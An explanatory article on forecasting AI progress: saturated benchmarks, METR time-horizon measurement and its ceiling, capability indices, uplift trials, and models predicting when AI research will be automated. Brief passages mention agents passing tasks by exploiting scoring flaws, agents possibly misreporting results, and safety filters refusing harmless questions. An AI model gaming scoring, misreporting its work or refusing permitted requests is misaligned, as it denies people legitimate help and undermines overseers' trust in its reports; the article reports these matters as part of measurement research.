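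In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published logistic forecasts for January 2026, which made it possible to test them against later scores. They first extended the trend in Elo ratings, which reflect how often users prefer one model's answers to another's, and then used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. On past data from 38 models, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of these trials involved forecasting only two months ahead.

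The year-ahead forecasts missed by 6 to 16 points on the two percentage benchmarks. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, and the best result at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecast was 66% and the best result was 82%. On RE-Bench, the forecast was 0.73 and the outcome was 1.13. The RE-Bench data came from agents that METR had made little effort to optimise, and the forecasters had warned that this might make their forecast too low. They expected AI to reach the human-expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI reached it in 2025, which was within the interval, but the interval was too wide to be of much use for planning.

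More recent studies have tried an easier problem, predicting how well an agent will do if it keeps working on the same task. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted S-curves with an adjustable maximum to average scores over 134 tasks from the first six and a half hours of work, and predicted the averages at twelve hours to within one point. For individual tasks, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) predicted twelve-hour scores from the scores at two and four hours, with a median error of 10.9%. A different curve, based on repeated attempts, did just as well at 10.7%, so a good fit does not prove that the logistic form is right. Forecasts by calendar date must also account for new models, whose scores can jump. The best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3.

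*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave models hints of varying strength and modelled their accuracy with S-curves whose lower and upper limits need not be 0 and 100%. This flexibility is useful for a test like MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. But it also adds parameters, and two or three scores cannot determine them all.

### How forecasters did

In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

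| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four percentage questions, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. But points are a misleading measure of error near a ceiling. The 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified and the 13-point error on OSWorld are almost equal in logits (0.55 and 0.57). Some forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores to be near the maximum by December, arguing that scores climb quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Others forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum, apparently without considering that there was one.

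Groups of 8 to 12 people on the forecasting site Metaculus made similar errors. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists their forecasts as 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld. Staff of the AI Futures Project did well overall, and three who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. But the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo and a colleague did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

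Expert panels have been much too cautious. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It solved five of 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points, but the forecast was still off by years. The institute's panels had also underestimated progress on MMLU and two other tests.

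Forecasts for 2026 again look too low on the Remote Labor Index. An undated snapshot of Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave a 50% chance to a best score below 30% and only an 11% chance to one between 40% and 50%, where Anthropic's figure falls. The market counts only scores published by the Center for AI Safety or Scale. By early March, a January forecast of METR's time horizon, which has no percentage ceiling, also looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). *AI and Its Consequences* did better on SWE-bench Verified, giving an 85% chance that a model would pass 90% by the end of August 2026.

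### How the scoring rule moves the ceiling

Humanity's First Exam contains 544 questions, in 136 families of four, that involve tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the top five were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, the same five averaged 86%. When one correct answer in those 16 was enough, all five scored 100%.

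A forecaster who tracked only single attempts would call the test saturated, but the stricter rule still separates the models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points under the stricter rule.

The size of the drop depends on how a model's errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it tends to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. The highest achievable score similarly depends on how faulty questions are distributed. If 2% of questions had wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score 98% on single attempts, but it could pass only about 92% of families of four if the faults were scattered across them. Refusals can also lower a score. Safety filters blocked some of Opus 5.5's answers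 to harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points under the stricter rule.

People do not reach 100% either. A single human rater answered 90.8% of the benchmark's original questions correctly, and all four raters were right on 63% of them. The best models score 98% on single attempts, which is above the level of an ordinary careful person, though they still make mistakes that a person would find absurd.

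### High scores and automated research

METR designed RE-Bench to track AI research automation. AI passed the human-expert level on it in 2025. But in mid-2026, by Anthropic's estimate, AI was still far from doubling the company's pace. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks have clean goals and quick feedback, and that few of them run in parallel, whereas researchers at AI companies work with millions of lines of code. An AI could do every RE-Bench task well and still have poor research taste.

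Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar objection to the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of paid work. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require talking to a client, work whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming. AI researchers spend much of their time on similar things, such as arguing with colleagues, waiting for experiments and maintaining internal code.

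Long projects also require more reliability than a single-attempt score measures. If a project has 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 97.8% of the time, it completes the project without an error only about a third of the time. An agent that checks its work can repair many of these errors, so its success rate may be much higher. That rate depends on how well the agent notices its own mistakes, which Kelly and colleagues did not test, because their models answered each question in one turn without tools.

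## When the best models exceed what a test can measure

METR's time horizon is a task length, measured in human working time, so it has no maximum score as a percentage does. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. But METR can only measure a horizon if it has tasks that are too hard for the AI, and in spring 2026 it ran short of them.

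### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks, asking them to work as fast as they can. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks: RE-Bench, a larger set called HCAST, and some very short software tasks for measuring models from before 2023.

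The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, but one in which success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β sets how sharply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6.

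A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and AIs are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always passed a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so a task that takes them eight hours may take an employee who knows the code much less.

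### Running out of hard tasks

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. If an AI passes every attempt, raising *h* always makes the results more probable, so the best estimate of *h* is infinite. A few failures on the longest tasks are enough to make the estimate finite, but it then depends heavily on those tasks.

In early 2025, METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure the best models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that models almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes and succeeded less than 10% of the time on those over about four hours. A year later, the suite included 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. On a 30-hour task, as long as any in the suite,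 a curve with *h* = 12 and β = 0.6 still predicts success 37% of the time. METR had no tasks long enough to show where the model would nearly always fail.

METR had already tried to add long tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and only about five tasks in the whole suite took 16 hours or more. The extra tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and its interval was again very wide. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

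### Why a capped reading is only a lower bound

Suppose horizons doubled every four months up to February, when the best model had a horizon of 12 hours. The test cannot measure horizons above 16 hours. The table shows what happens if growth then slows, stays the same or speeds up.

| Doubling time after February | True horizon in June | True horizon in October | Reading in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
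| 8 months | 17 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours or more |
| 4 months | 24 hours | 48 hours | 16 hours or more |
| 2 months | 48 hours | 192 hours | 16 hours or more |

By October the fastest trend is eight times as high as the slowest, but the test gives the same reading for all three. If a forecaster plots these readings as 16 hours, growth will appear to stop, though it continues in all three cases. Leaving the capped models out also biases the trend, because only the weaker models remain. The correct entry is "at least 16 hours", which statisticians call a censored observation. It can still rule out very slow growth, because horizons must double at least every ten months or so to get from 12 hours to 16 by June.

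The actual readings are consistent with an even wider range of growth rates. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out about two months apart. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 16 hours, the doubling time between them was about five months. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was less than a month, and if it was 8.5 hours, Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6. Because models tend to fail on the same tasks, comparing two of them is somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, but not reliable enough to distinguish a steady trend from a much faster one.

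The same problem came up in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but they were also consistent with a much larger one, so the better evidence for "on-trend" was additional information that Anthropic had supplied.

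### How precise the estimates were below the ceiling

Even below 16 hours, a time horizon is a rough figure because the task lengths it relies on are uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels, since tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

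Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

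A handful of tasks can have just as much influence. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is only due to how few long tasks there are.

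Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon, but one correction raises it. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It is therefore unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

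The growth rate is more reliable than the level, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The choice of tasks affects it more. When METR moved from its original suite to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for older models went down while those for newer ones went up. An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. Human completion times are missing for most of the longest tasks, which determine how fast the latest models seem to be improving.

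Doubling the time horizon may not always take the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of tasks for AI vary more freely with the time they take people. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimated a horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the growth between them was in this easier range. Later doublings probably required larger improvements, so a constant doubling time could conceal accelerating progress in ability.

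*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a much faster trend in the length of the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI can be less reliable on those tasks and still beat them. Many of those failures probably happened because contractors lost interest or ran into technical trouble, not because the tasks exceeded human ability, so the result is not a strong reason to expect faster progress.

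These figures apply mainly to software. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because they perceive images poorly. That gap matters less for forecasting AI research, since researchers mostly work with code. It matters more that the tasks, like those in RE-Bench, are tidier than real research. AI companies also train their models on tasks that a program can grade, so it is hard to write a test of that kind that doesn't overstate the models' abilities.

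### Adding longer tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a new suite that METR released in November 2026, with tasks that would take people far longer than those in version 1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Someone who had read the May result as 16 hours, rather than at least 16 hours, would have expected much less.

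The new figure still should not go on the same graph as the old ones without adjustment. The move to version 1.1 alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57%. To measure growth across two suites, METR has to run the same models on both.

The new suite also includes open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are still far from the highest performance that tasks like these can measure, but people have to grade the work, which is slow.

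Longer tasks are expensive to time. To time three people on a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work, and more if some fail. If a researcher instead estimates that the task takes 40 hours, with the same accuracy as before, the true length could easily be anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Very long tasks are also hard to define. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Real projects that last months usually involve colleagues and changes of plan, which METR's earlier suites left out.

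### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Another approach combines tests so that harder ones can measure the best models after easier ones reach their limits. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which the logit of a score depends on the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. The logits are 2 and −2, so if scores on both benchmarks respond equally strongly to ability, the hard one is 4 units more difficult. A stronger model gets almost everything right on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark can't measure its ability precisely. If it scores 50% on the hard one, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which puts it 2 units above the first model. This method doesn't require timing humans, and most of the scores it uses already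 exist.

This only works while people keep writing harder benchmarks and some models get middling scores on both the old and new ones. The index is also biased towards work that is easy to check, because its benchmarks are. That may be why the two top-ranked models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

The meaning of a unit of the index is also disputed. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius always represent the same change in temperature. Benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 20, progress has doubled only if the new points represent as much improvement as the old ones. Each unit of the ECI does have a definite meaning, since it multiplies a model's odds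 of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. But multiplying the odds by that factor may add a lot of usefulness at one level of capability and very little at another, so Lewis's objection still applies to any claim about how fast AI is becoming more useful.

Forecasters sometimes convert ECI scores into time horizons, which adds another source of error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

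The gap is probably real, because everyday work is messier than a test, but 80% horizons exaggerate it. If one in five requests fails for a reason unrelated to length, such as missing information, the AI succeeds at most 80% of the time on even the shortest tasks. Its 80% horizon is then almost zero, even if it completes most week-long tasks. METR makes the same point about 99% horizons, which would be zero for every model if 2% of the tasks were broken. A comparison of 50% horizons would be less sensitive to such failures.

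### Measuring real outcomes

Researchers can also skip the test and measure how much AI helps people. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the jobs that AI does best, as developers did in METR's earlier trial. The score also has no obvious maximum until the program nears the limits of the hardware.

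The experiment covered one task and compared two AIs with each other rather than with no AI. Fable 5's advantage could be much smaller on work where success is harder to measure than running time. Each participant requires a day of a skilled person's time, so METR can't easily repeat the experiment across dozens of tasks.

METR has also proposed an expenditure horizon, based on the point where AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that this doesn't measure how well people and AI would do together, which would again take a controlled experiment. Revenue is easier to track and has no upper limit. But an AI company can also increase its revenue by buying more chips or finding new customers for an old model, and revenue gives no information about models that the company uses only internally.

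AI companies hold the most direct evidence about AI research, and METR has come to depend on it. For its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, based mainly on answers from Anthropic and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

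Anthropic gave METR much more access for the assessment that found the company's pace of AI R&D had doubled. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even with the added access, the estimate was imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around the doubling as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

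## Estimating when AI research will be automated

Test results and internal company data show how much of AI research AI can already do. To predict when AI will do all of it, a forecaster also has to estimate how capable an AI must be to take over, how fast AI is approaching that level, and how much it will speed up its own development on the way. The AI Futures Model uses 33 parameters, while Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, uses eight. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

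### Inside the AI Futures Model

The model simulates a leading AI company from year to year. Forecasters enter how fast its workforce and its compute will grow, and they usually assume that growth slows as chips, money and electricity become harder to get. The model then goes round a loop:

1. Human programmers and AI agents supply coding labour. The agents can do only some coding tasks, and their share grows as AI improves.
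2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one.
4. The results make its software more efficient, but each further gain takes more research than the last.
5. More efficient software and larger training runs raise the company's effective compute, which sets the ability of its best AI the next time round.

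At steps 1 and 2 the model has to combine two inputs, and it uses a standard formula from economics:

output = (*a* × *X*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *Y*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *X* and *Y* are the inputs, *a* is a weight, and ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is very negative, the scarcer input determines the output, as in Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Model sets ρ to about −2 between different coding tasks and about −0.15 between labour and compute. If ρ is negative, even unlimited coding labour yields a limited number of experiments.

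In August 2026 the project added a delay to step 5, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a model with it. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The project's model still doesn't represent data separately, and instead treats data as improving at the same pace as algorithms. Eli Lifland thinks modeling data properly would make the predicted dates slightly later.

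### Three anchors for the automated coder

The loop gives the path of effective compute, but not how much an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate that amount.

The original method uses METR's time horizons. The forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder would have, and the model calculates when AI will reach it. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. The project also shortened its estimate of the horizon's current doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. These and other changes moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

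Nobody knows what horizon AI would need to automate AI research, and it may not be finite. Measured horizons also depend on the tasks. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests. Naam found that the 80% horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. If the gap between METR's tests and companies' own work were constant, forecasters could allow for it by requiring a longer horizon on the tests. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, so the growth rate is in doubt too.

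Forecasters also estimate the date by extrapolating the leading AI developer's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in August the AI Futures Project put the index's growth at 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they assume five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder, and project when revenue will reach that amount. At sixfold growth, a guess that is ten times too low makes the date about 15 months too early. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to customers, as well as on AI capabilities.

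The project gives most weight to coding uplift. A forecaster enters today's uplift and its rate of growth, and the model uses them to estimate the level of ability at which AI could do all coding tasks.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring. They tried to choose their parameters without looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before choosing the uplift values. The methods also share assumptions about compute, labour and the research loop, so their agreement does little to rule out errors in those assumptions. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead did not fully trust that figure and lowered it to 60%.

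### Working through the uplift method

The simplified version needs three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecaster subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*U* − 1) × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

*U* is the uplift today and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's values in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, these take 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

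The table repeats the calculation with other values. The uplift of 1.04 is the lower figure from METR's second trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The uplift of 4 is the average from Anthropic's April survey.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 | July 2032 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
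| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The threshold affects the date less. The full model sets it at 32 in the median case, and Kokotajlo lowered it because companies can also use AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than human work. Using 32 with Kokotajlo's other values delays the date by less than four months.

The doubling time is hard to estimate because the early uplift was so small. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was well above the long-term trend in ability. The AI Futures Project adjusted for this by estimating when a model that good would have appeared on the trend, and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If staff reported twice the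 true excess in both surveys, the doubling time would be the same, but an error in only one survey would change it. Had the first uplift been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the same calculation would have given 4.9 months, close to the 5 months that Kokotajlo chose. He chose it partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the survey-based figure was too short.

A commenter on the August forecast made the more basic objection that even a large speedup of human programmers may not show that AI can work without them. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 95% of coding instantly and none of the rest, uplift would be 20x, but a company that removed its programmers would finish nothing. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem partly by allowing some substitution between tasks and partly by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Measuring what AI agents finish without supervision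 would test that assumption more directly than another uplift survey.

Halstead also suggests that AI's judgement and trustworthiness could become the bottleneck. A programmer saves less time if they have to check whether an agent is reporting its results honestly. If judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than technical skill, the uplift trend will slow before it reaches 20.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

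Kwa's model treats coding and research taste as one kind of work and doesn't use time horizons. It has three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*<sup>1 − β</sup>

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup> × *C*<sup>ζ</sup>

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))<sup>*v*</sup>)

*S* is software efficiency, *R* research output, *L* human labour and *C* compute. *f* is the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do, and *E* is the effective compute at which *f* is one half.

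The first equation describes how software improves. Its parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and Kwa takes it to be between 0.3 and 1. If β is 0.65, research output has to grow nearly threefold a year to keep software efficiency growing at Kwa's initial rate of fivefold a year.

The second equation gives research output. People work only on what AI cannot do, so when AI does 99% of the work, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. But Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. If labour's exponent, α, is 0.2, automating 99% of the work multiplies research output by only 100<sup>0.2</sup>, or 2.5, with the same staff and chips. More of the growth in the model comes from compute, which rises 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

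The third equation converts ability into the share of work automated, and its parameter *v* sets how much a gain in effective compute raises that share. If 1/*v* is 2.8, near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 16 times as much effective compute.

Kwa starts with 25% to 50% automation in January 2026, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33 to 2, and samples the parameters at random. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold. The date of 99% automation depends mainly on β and *v*. Even with β at 0.9, the median is 2034, and Kwa finds that it falls after 2036 only if both parameters are unfavourable.

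Kwa made several assumptions that push the predicted date of automation later, including that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for too little work on the others, and that time horizons do not accelerate on their own. The first assumption limits the labour speed-up to a factor of 10 when 90% of tasks are automated, whereas the standard formula with a ρ of −2 would allow about 32. Kwa's formula for combining labour and compute pushes the date earlier, because it lets unlimited compute produce unlimited research output.

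The parameters were educated guesses from about 15 hours of work. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little before 2025. The exercise is useful because a much simpler model, built cautiously, still gives a date in the early 2030s.

### Why it matters whether the curve can pass 100%

In Kwa's model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the forecast has to use 99% as a substitute. The AI Futures Model uses a similar S-curve for coding, but its default limit is 105%, and anything above 100% counts as complete. The curve therefore reaches 100% at a definite level of ability, which makes it possible to estimate when the automated coder will arrive.

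The table compares two curves with the same steepness (1/*v* = 2.8). Effective compute is a multiple of the amount needed for 50% automation.

| Effective compute | Automation with a limit of 100% | With a limit of 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 5,700 | 96% | 100% |
| 390,000 | 99% | 100% |

The curves are close until most of the work is automated. After that, the curve with a limit of 100% needs nearly 70 times as much effective compute to reach 99% as the other needs to reach 100%. At Kwa's initial growth rates of 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold a year for compute, the difference is about 20 months, or less if AI speeds up research in the meantime.

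The AI Futures Project argues that a limit of exactly 100% is unrealistic because it implies that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. This is a good reason to expect full automation eventually, but it doesn't support the specific limit of 105%, which Kwa considers somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 101%, reaching full automation would take about 420,000 times the effective compute at the halfway point, almost the same as reaching 99% on Kwa's curve.

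How the curve's shape affects the project's dates depends on the anchor. If the anchor is time horizons or revenue, it sets the ability required for an automated coder, and the curve only affects how much AI speeds up research before that ability is reached. If the anchor is uplift, the model calculates the required ability from the curve, so the curve's shape directly affects the date.

### Do time horizons grow faster than exponentially?

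If time horizons grow exponentially, every doubling takes the same time. The AI Futures Model has a parameter that can make each doubling easier than the last, even without faster research. This parameter accounts for the range of 2028 to 2049 in Kwa's METR note. Another user of the December 2025 model set it for exponential growth in effective compute and got a forecast of 2042.

A simpler calculation shows why the effect is so large. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.25 months, the middle of the project's range, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

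| Required 80% horizon | All doublings take 4.25 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | August 2028 | December 2027 |
| One year | November 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three years | June 2030 | September 2028 |
| A thousand years | June 2033 | March 2029 |
| Infinite | Never | August 2029 |

If the doubling time stays constant, the forecaster's guess about the required horizon can move the date by years. If doublings keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them take only ten times as long as the first, so even a very long required horizon delays the date only a little.

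The main argument that horizons will grow at an accelerating rate is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, horizons cannot keep doubling at a constant rate until it arrives. Long tasks may also require few skills that somewhat shorter ones don't. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, while going from hour-long to day-long tasks may require learning to plan.

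*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and AI was beginning to help with research. Either could shorten the doubling time without longer tasks becoming inherently easier. A forecaster who treats the whole change as inherent acceleration and then adds a speed-up from automation counts some of automation's effect twice.

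The argument from an infinite horizon also doesn't show when growth would accelerate. Growth could stay exponential for years and accelerate only near the end, and METR has few tasks long enough to show when that happens. The August 2026 forecasters called the disagreement a major weakness of their original method. It affects their uplift method much less because that method extrapolates about four doublings instead of eleven. If each doubling of Kokotajlo's excess uplift took 10% less time than the last, the automated coder would arrive only three months earlier, compared with 17 months for a one-year horizon in the table.

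### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The dispute became public in June 2025, when the blogger titotal published a long critique of the calculations behind AI 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon of a superhuman coder. In some of its simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

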